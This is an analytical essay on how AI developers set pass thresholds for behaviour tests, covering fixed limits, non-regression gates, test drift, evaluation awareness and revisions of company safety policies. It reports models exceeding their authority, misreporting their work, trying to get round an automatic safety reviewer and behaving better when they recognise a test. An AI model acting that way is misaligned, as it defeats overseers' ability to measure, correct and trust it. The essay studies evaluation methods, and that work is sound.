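A model can pass a test for each part of a behaviour without showing the behaviour as a whole. For example, if a developer scores candour by asking the model whether it made any mistakes and checking that its statements are true, the model could learn to admit mistakes only when asked. Adding a test for volunteered bad news would help, but a model that mentions every trivial problem would pass it and make the important ones hard to find. Microsoft acknowledges that many of its 15 behaviours can conflict and that researchers have not yet settled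 how to measure human flourishing.

Limits on individual behaviours are most useful as minimum requirements. A threshold can rule out a model that often gives false reassurance, because that model lacks candour whatever else it does well. If a model meets every limit, the developer still needs people to read long conversations and judge the overall pattern. Expert testers thought the April 2025 update to GPT-4o was slightly off, even though its test scores were good.

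### Written standards and who decides

Several developers publish documents describing how they want their models to behave, including OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Such documents make grading less arbitrary. In OpenAI's political test, for example, a refusal counts as bias only if it has no valid justification under the Model Spec. Under the Model Spec's mental health guidance, models should respect users' real-world relationships and avoid affirming baseless beliefs that may be linked to distress.

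A fixed threshold requires *p* ≤ *T*, where *p* is the failure rate and *T* is the highest acceptable rate. A written standard helps define what counts as a failure, and therefore *p*, but it does not set *T*. For example, Anthropic lists the conduct it wants from Claude on political topics and accepts that Claude may sometimes depart from it, but does not say how often is too often.

Microsoft's draft code would have the company's models treat any violation of it as a failure, according to Business Standard's *Microsoft drafts AI code to keep all future systems under human control*. A grader can use this rule to score one answer, but it does not set *T* at zero, because a developer still has to decide how many failures should stop a release. Microsoft does not expect perfect compliance. NDTV Profit's *Microsoft Publishes 'Humanist AI' Code Of Conduct As Superintelligence Looms* reports that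 the company calls the code a "north star" and accepts that models may behave differently in ambiguous or new situations.

Someone must also have the authority to choose the threshold. Koessler and colleagues prefer that regulators make such choices. That is reasonable for biological weapons, but the government is a party to the dispute over political balance. Fortune (2025) describes Anthropic publicising its neutrality while the Trump administration stepped up a campaign against "woke AI". An executive order of July 2025 aims to keep such systems out of government use, but Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) notes that it was unclear how companies could comply. A numerical threshold would make compliance clearer, but it would let whoever holds office define balance.

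Developers could instead base a threshold on how the public perceives a model's answers. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes research by the political economist Andrew Hall and two co-authors, who found that users overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. A small change to the prompt made many models more neutral, and more users trusted the result. Hall suggests that companies could measure these perceptions and adjust their models to match. For example, a developer could require that the shares of users who see a left-wing and a right-wing slant differ by no more than ten percentage points. People may see a slant in an accurate answer they dislike, so the threshold should apply only to framing and emphasis, and a separate test should cover factual accuracy.

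Microsoft also opened its draft to public comment for six weeks and planned to publish a revised version towards the end of 2026, to guide models from 2027 (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*). One open question, which OpenAI had put to clinicians, was how a model should treat someone in a sensitive state. The two approaches can complement each other, because clinicians know more about which answers help a person in crisis, while the public has a better claim to decide how far a model should intervene in someone's private life. However, people who respond to a consultation are rarely typical, so a developer that wants a number would do better to survey a random sample.

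### "No worse" also needs a value judgement

Given these difficulties, a developer might prefer to compare a new model with its predecessor. It would then only have to check that the new model is at least as candid as the old one, without deciding how candid a model should be. This works if the new model is at least as good on every measure, in which case the developer has only had to choose what to measure.

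Most candidates are better in some ways and worse in others. Suppose a developer tests how two models comment on users' business plans, with these invented results:

| | Failed to mention a serious flaw | Was needlessly hurtful |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 20% | 4% |
| Candidate | 12% | 7% |

The candidate is more candid and less kind. In 100 conversations, it points out eight more serious flaws and hurts three more people. To decide whether it is "no worse", the developer can give each fault a weight. Let *w* be the number of missed flaws that are as bad as one hurtful answer. The candidate is better overall if

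$$8 > 3w, \quad \text{that is, if } w < 2.67$$

A developer that considers a hurtful answer twice as bad as a missed flaw would release the candidate, while one that considers it three times as bad would hold it back. The right weight may also depend on the user, since someone about to invest their savings in the business probably needs candour more than a teenager doing a school project does.

A developer that doesn't state a weight still sets one through its procedure. If it averages the results of nine tests of candour and one of kindness, candour gets nine times the weight. If it asks users which answer they prefer, it adopts their weights, as OpenAI did in its A/B test of the GPT-4o update.

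Setting two fixed thresholds also requires a value judgement. If the limits are 15% for missed flaws and 8% for hurtful answers, the candidate passes and the incumbent fails. The developer has to justify the 15% and the 8%, though it does not have to say how many missed flaws equal one hurtful answer. With a non-regression gate, the developer avoids that work by accepting the incumbent's mix of candour and kindness as the standard, even though that mix may be only a by-product of earlier training.

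Requiring no loss on any measure avoids having to weight the measures against each other, but it blocks most changes. Suppose a gate has ten independent measures, and a typical candidate has a 20% chance of getting worse by more than the allowed margin on each. Its chance of passing all ten is 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 11%. With 20 measures, it is about 1%.

In Anthropic's political test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 11 percentage points less likely than Claude Opus 4.1 to acknowledge opposing views, but two points less likely to refuse. If a new model could be at most one point worse than its predecessor on any measure, neither model could replace the other, and Anthropic would keep whichever it had built first.

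### Staying within scope or finishing the task

OpenAI faced this choice with GPT-6.1 Astra, which gave up less easily than earlier models but was held back for exceeding its authority and misreporting its work. In a statement reported by CBS News, Saachi Jain called giving up too easily "laziness" and described a trade-off between avoiding it and staying within scope. In the fuller version quoted in IT Pro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, Jain said a developer has to find "the right line" between the two.

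Finding that line requires a value judgement even if the developer compares the candidate only with its predecessor. A model that meets a locked folder can stop, ask the user or look for a way in. If OpenAI trains it to persist, it will probably finish more tasks and also break into more folders. OpenAI held GPT-6.1 Astra back because it judged that the gain in persistence did not make up for the other faults. It did not say how large a gain would have been enough, or whether any gain could be.

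Microsoft's draft code gives a more definite answer by ranking human control above finishing the task. Its models must never widen a task beyond what people have authorised, and must fail the task if completing it would require breaking the rules, according to Tom's Guide's *People matter more than AI*. The code also ranks a model's instructions, with absolute constraints first, then the policies of the business that deploys the model, then the user's preferences, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*. Microsoft accepts these limits "even if that means compromising on ultimate generality, autonomy, or capability", according to the draft as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *MSFT Stock Gains 2%*.

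This ranking changes how a developer should score its tests. Suppose two models each attempt 100 tasks:

| | Finished within the rules | Finished by breaking a rule | Not finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent model | 70 | 10 | 20 |
| Cautious model | 72 | 0 | 28 |

The persistent model wins 80 to 72 on the usual count of finished tasks. If a broken rule counts as a failure, the cautious model wins 72 to 70. But this scoring still treats a broken rule as no worse than an unfinished task. If the persistent model had finished 75 tasks within the rules and ten by breaking them, it would win 75 to 72 despite the ten violations. To put control first, the developer has to compare violations before finished tasks.

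The ranking also does not settle how to handle laziness. A model must fail a task when it could finish only by breaking a rule. A model that gives up whenever it is unsure breaks no rule, but it leaves much authorised work undone. Microsoft would still need a limit on how often its models stop unnecessarily, or a comparison that detects when they start doing so more often.

A strict ranking is also hard to apply to test results. Two models almost never have exactly the same violation rate, so the developer would nearly always choose the one with fewer violations, even if the difference was tiny and the other model finished twice as many tasks. A margin would solve this problem by treating small differences in violations as ties. But it can also produce a circle, as three invented versions show:

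| Version | Unauthorised actions | Tasks finished |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0% | 60% |
| B | 1.4% | 70% |
| C | 1.8% | 80% |

With a margin of 0.5 percentage points, B ties with A on control and finishes more tasks, so it replaces A. C replaces B for the same reason. But C is 0.8 points worse than A on control, so A would beat C in a direct comparison. Although the developer followed a rule that puts control first, the rate of unauthorised actions nearly doubled in two releases.

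A fixed limit of 1.5% on unauthorised actions would break the circle, because it would rule out C whichever version is in service and leave B as the best of the rest. The developer would then have to defend 1.5% as the right number, which it did not have to do when it only compared versions.

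## Whether a fixed threshold stays fixed

A limit of 1.5% on unauthorised actions can prevent a gradual decline only if 1.5% means the same thing at every release. It may not, because developers replace their tests, models get better at recognising tests, and companies rewrite their own thresholds. All three can also affect a non-regression gate, though not equally.

### When the tests change

OpenAI retires a test once its models score too well for the results to distinguish between them. By the time it published the GPT-6 Astra system card, it had dropped two tests of *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page. A related test, of whether users can override higher-priority instructions, may be dropped next, since GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.99% of the attacks. OpenAI builds many of its newer tests around cases that its existing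 models handle badly, so these tests start out hard.

A required score then changes meaning even if the number stays the same. Suppose a developer requires a model to handle 95% of test prompts safely, and every model handles 99% of the easy ones. The table shows what happens as the share of hard prompts grows.

| Hard prompts in the test | Score of a model that handles 80% of hard prompts | Hard prompts a model must handle to score 95% |
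|---|---|---|
| 20% | 95.2% | 79% |
| 50% | 89.5% | 91% |
| 80% | 83.8% | 94% |

The same model passes the first test and fails the other two. To keep the original standard on the second test, the developer would have to lower the required score to 89%. Outsiders who saw only the old and new required scores could not tell whether the developer had corrected the threshold or weakened the standard.

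Small revisions to a test can also affect whether a model meets a fixed threshold. Between 3 and 22 September 2026, OpenAI slightly updated five of its alignment tests and ran GPT-5.6 Sol on them again. The share of runs in which the model tried to get round an automatic safety reviewer rose from 5% to 7.3%, although chance or a later version of the model may account for part of the rise. Under a fixed limit of 6%, GPT-5.6 Sol would have passed the first time and failed the second. OpenAI has also raised the number of kinds of misbehaviour that it tracks in coding work from 6 to 11, which would make any fixed limit on the total number of flags harder to meet.

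A fixed test can become easier because developers train new models to resist the kinds of attack it contains. On OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreaks, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of the high-risk biology prompts and GPT-6 Astra refused 97.3%. The older model would have fallen far short of a 95% threshold, which GPT-6 Astra meets in three of the five categories. If OpenAI writes its next set to defeat GPT-6 Astra, the same threshold will again be very hard to meet.

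Changes in how models write can also distort a score. HealthBench tests answers to health questions, and OpenAI adjusts the scores for length because longer answers tend to earn more points. GPT-6 Sol's answers were about 45% shorter than GPT-5.6 Sol's, below the range OpenAI had used to calibrate the adjustment. GPT-6 Sol scored 53.2, compared with 57.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol, though it did slightly better on a newer version of the test for clinicians. A fixed minimum of 55 would have blocked GPT-6 Sol, possibly only because its answers were shorter.

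### When models recognise the tests

In OpenAI's simulation of its staff's coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning showed signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original work, which came from several models. In Apollo Research's own tests, 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's runs included a remark that it might be in a test, compared with 27.7% of GPT-5.5's runs at the same reasoning effort. At maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra's rate was 50.6%. Apollo therefore gave little weight to the low rates of misbehaviour it had measured.

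Let *a* be the share of tests a model recognises and *q* its rate of misbehaviour when it does not suspect a test. If the model always behaves well when it recognises a test, the measured rate is

$$p_{\text{measured}} = (1 - a)\,q$$

A model can then get worse in real use without its test score changing, as these invented figures show:

| Version | Tests recognised | Misbehaviour in real use | Misbehaviour in tests |
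|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 5.0% | 4.5% |
| Second | 30% | 6.4% | 4.5% |
| Third | 50% | 9.0% | 4.5% |

All three versions meet a fixed threshold of 5%. The second and third also pass a non-regression gate with no margin, because each scores the same as the version before it. Comparing two models cancels the effect of their recognising tests only if both recognise the same share.

The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much test awareness could have distorted the comparison between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. If the two models behaved equally well in real use, but GPT-6 Astra recognised 9.6% of tests and GPT-5.6 Sol recognised 2.8%, GPT-6 Astra's measured rate would be about 7% lower. OpenAI reported 53% fewer severe flags for GPT-6 Astra. For awareness to explain the whole difference, GPT-6 Astra would have had to recognise about 55% of the tasks as tests and mention this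 in only about one in six of those. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model had mentioned a test, GPT-6 Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags.

These checks depend on what the models write in their reasoning, which GPT-6 Astra can control better than its predecessor. When OpenAI told the models how to write their reasoning, GPT-6 Astra complied in 60.9% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1%, for reasoning of similar length. OpenAI therefore also measured how realistic its simulation was. It gave an AI judge pairs of records, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. The judge picked GPT-6 Astra's simulated record as the real one 42.6% of the time; a rate of 50% would mean it could not tell the two apart.

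Awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. A model that thinks it is in a toy environment may be careless because it believes nothing is at stake. A developer therefore cannot correct a score by adding a few points for awareness.

### When companies rewrite the thresholds

All twelve company policies that METR compared in December 2025 provide for updates. Anthropic (2026) describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as an attempt to deal with risks that do not yet exist when the company writes the policy, so some revision is to be expected. The companies' own records include these changes:

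| Date | Company | Change | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 October 2024 | Anthropic | Extended the longest interval between full capability tests from three months to six | Teams were rushing their tests |
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI | Stopped tracking persuasion under its framework | Persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic | Stopped promising to keep its models' risk acceptable whatever rivals did | Pausing alone could leave the least careful developers setting the pace |
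| 8 July 2026 | Anthropic | Narrowed its threshold for automated AI research | The earlier wording was unclear if overall progress stayed steady |

Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that, before the October 2024 policy revision, it finished its latest tests three days late, but says the delay improved them and posed minimal risk. In that revision, it stopped specifying its tests in advance because the most accurate ones changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand.

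In its 2025 framework, OpenAI argued that persuasion often needs society-wide solutions, and said it would keep studying the problem and investigating misuse outside the framework. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the revision as a sharper focus on the most important risks. Fortune (2025) reports that experts were divided, with some praising the clearer categories and the greater attention to models that copy themselves or evade safeguards, while others had concerns. According to Fortune, OpenAI had previously said it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium risk", but the new framework allows the release of a High model with adequate safeguards.

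Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains the company's February 2026 change by arguing that if one careful developer paused while others continued with weak protections, it could lose its ability to do safety research and the world could become less safe. Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a significant lead and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It also promises to delay if all its competitors can make such an argument and it has not yet matched their protections. If a careless competitor is close behind, Anthropic makes no firm promise to delay, though it says it would strongly consider a pause.

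Such conditions make a fixed threshold partly a comparison with rivals. OpenAI's clause on competitors has a similar effect, since it requires OpenAI's safeguards to stay stronger than those of the company that acted first. If several developers adopted clauses like these, the least careful one could determine how far the others were allowed to relax their requirements.

GovAI concluded that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it would not follow, but worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Zvi Mowshowitz reports on his blog, thezvi, that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises from AI companies worthless.

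Changing a threshold's wording can also move it. The February version described AI research that could compress two years of progress into one. This could mean either that AI capabilities improve twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive. In April, Anthropic specified the first. In July, it added that the threshold is not crossed if AI speeds up research but other factors slow progress by as much. Anthropic said the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". By November, when it announced that it had met the threshold, it had revised the definition twice.

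Not every revision loosens a policy. In 2025, OpenAI said it expected to update its framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI began a rewrite in August 2026 as Astra neared that level in cybersecurity, and that OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs.

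The law now makes it harder for companies to change their frameworks quietly. According to METR, companies that sign the EU Code must record how and why they changed their frameworks, and California requires large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change. Under the California rule, a company can still loosen a threshold without anyone's permission if it explains why.

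### Which rule suffers more

For a single release, a new test makes a fixed threshold harder to apply than a non-regression gate. With a fixed threshold, the developer has to work out which score on the new test matches the old requirement, whereas with a non-regression gate it can run both models on the new test and compare them directly.

Over many releases, the non-regression gate has a different problem. Suppose a developer uses a new test each time, with these results:

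| Release | Test | Predecessor's failure rate | New model's failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| B replaces A | First | 4% | 5% |
| C replaces B | Second | 12% | 13% |
| D replaces C | Third | 30% | 31% |

Each comparison is sound, and each loss is within a margin of one percentage point. But the three losses do not add up to three points, because a point on the third test does not mean the same as a point on the first. Multiplying the ratios of the failure rates gives a rise of 40%, but this is no more reliable, because it assumes that those ratios would be the same on every test. The developer can find the total change on any one of these tests only by running both A and D on it.

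Comparing OpenAI's results across two versions of a test could be similarly misleading. GPT-5.6 Sol misreported its coding work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra on one version, and nearly eight times as often as GPT-6 Sol on the updated version. Combining the two figures gives GPT-6 Sol about half GPT-6 Astra's rate of misreporting, but the change in the test may explain some of the difference. OpenAI avoided this problem by running GPT-6 Astra on the updated version as well.

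Policy revisions undermine a fixed threshold more than a non-regression gate, which compares a model with its predecessor, because the threshold's main advantage is that it withstands pressure. But a developer can also loosen a non-regression gate by widening the margin or dropping a measure. Both rules can give the wrong result if a model recognizes that it is being evaluated and behaves differently.

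### Rerunning old models

A developer that runs its old models on each new test can see the total change since an early version. It can also carry a fixed threshold over to the new test. If a model that barely met the old threshold scores 89% on the new test, then 89% is a reasonable new threshold.

Comparing a new model with every earlier version takes more runs as versions accumulate. At the pace of OpenAI's Sol line, a developer would have 36 versions after two years. Comparing a new model with all of them would take 37 runs per test, while comparing it with only four milestones would take five. OpenAI notes that its figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it first tested, so the reference may have changed even if the model's name has not.

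Old models also become less useful for comparison as tests get harder. GPT-5.5 refused 11.5% of OpenAI's high-risk biology jailbreaks, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8%. Attackers wrote the prompts to defeat earlier models, so these scores are weak evidence of which of the two was safer with ordinary requests. If every old model fails nearly every prompt, the test can't rank them.

An easier way to check a new grader is to have it mark the old model's saved answers. If the old model had a 5% failure rate under the old grader and the new model has a 7% rate under the new one, the developer can regrade the old answers. If their failure rate also rises to 7%, the change of grader probably explains the increase. This doesn't work if the developer has changed the prompts, and it is harder for long tasks in which a model's actions affect what happens next.

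### Secret questions that stay the same

A developer can also keep a set of prompts secret and give the same set to every model. If scores rise on published prompts but not on similar secret ones, the developer may have trained the model on the published ones, deliberately or by accident.

Keeping test prompts secret becomes less effective as the prompts are reused. Even if an outside body holds them, a developer that runs the model on its own computers receives them with every test. If the developer uses the results to choose between candidate models, it gradually selects models that suit those particular prompts.

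One solution is to write a large set of prompts at the start, divide it at random into batches and use a new batch for each release. The batches differ in difficulty only by chance, and no model has seen the new one. But each test is smaller and so less precise. With 5,000 prompts and a failure rate of 5%, the standard error is about 0.3 percentage points for the whole set but about 1 point for a batch of 500. After ten releases the batches run out, and the developer has to write a new set and link it to the old one.

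Prompts also go out of date. A set from early 2026, for example, would contain few tasks for always-on agents.

### How school examiners link tests

Examination boards write new questions every year because pupils talk about the old ones. To keep the meaning of a pass the same, a board can include some *anchor questions* from an earlier test. If this year's pupils do as well as last year's on the anchors but worse on the rest of the test, the new questions are probably harder, and the board can lower the pass mark.

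A simple statistical model for this, the Rasch model, gives each pupil a level of skill *θ* and each question a difficulty *b*:

$$\text{odds of a correct answer} = e^{\theta - b}$$

Making every question harder by the same amount divides every model's odds of success by the same number. An AI developer could therefore convert a threshold from an old test to a new one by running the same model on both. Suppose the prompts within each test are equally hard, and a model handles 95% of the old ones and 90% of the new ones. Its odds fall from 19:1 to 9:1, a factor of about 2.1. An old threshold of 98%, or 49:1, should then become about 23:1, or about 95.9%.

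Errors build up along a chain of such conversions, especially if they all go in the same direction, just as small losses build up along a chain of releases. Linking each new test directly to the original avoids the chain, as long as the original is still hard enough to be useful.

The way examiners present a question can also change its difficulty. In 1986, reading scores in a long-running national assessment of American pupils fell implausibly fast at ages 9 and 17. Researchers later tested pupils with both the old and new booklets and traced much of the fall to changes in the order and timing of the questions. An AI developer could face the same problem if it kept its prompts but changed the tools or instructions that came with them.

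Linking is harder for AI models than for pupils. An examination board can estimate how hard each question is from thousands of people's results, while a developer may have results from only a few models. The method also assumes that questions hard for one test-taker are hard for the others. Developers break that assumption when they train a new model on its predecessor's failures, because the prompts that were hardest for the old model can become easy for the new one. GPT-6 Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's test of attacks outside the assigned task and much worse on AISI's, so no single scale of difficulty could link those two tests.
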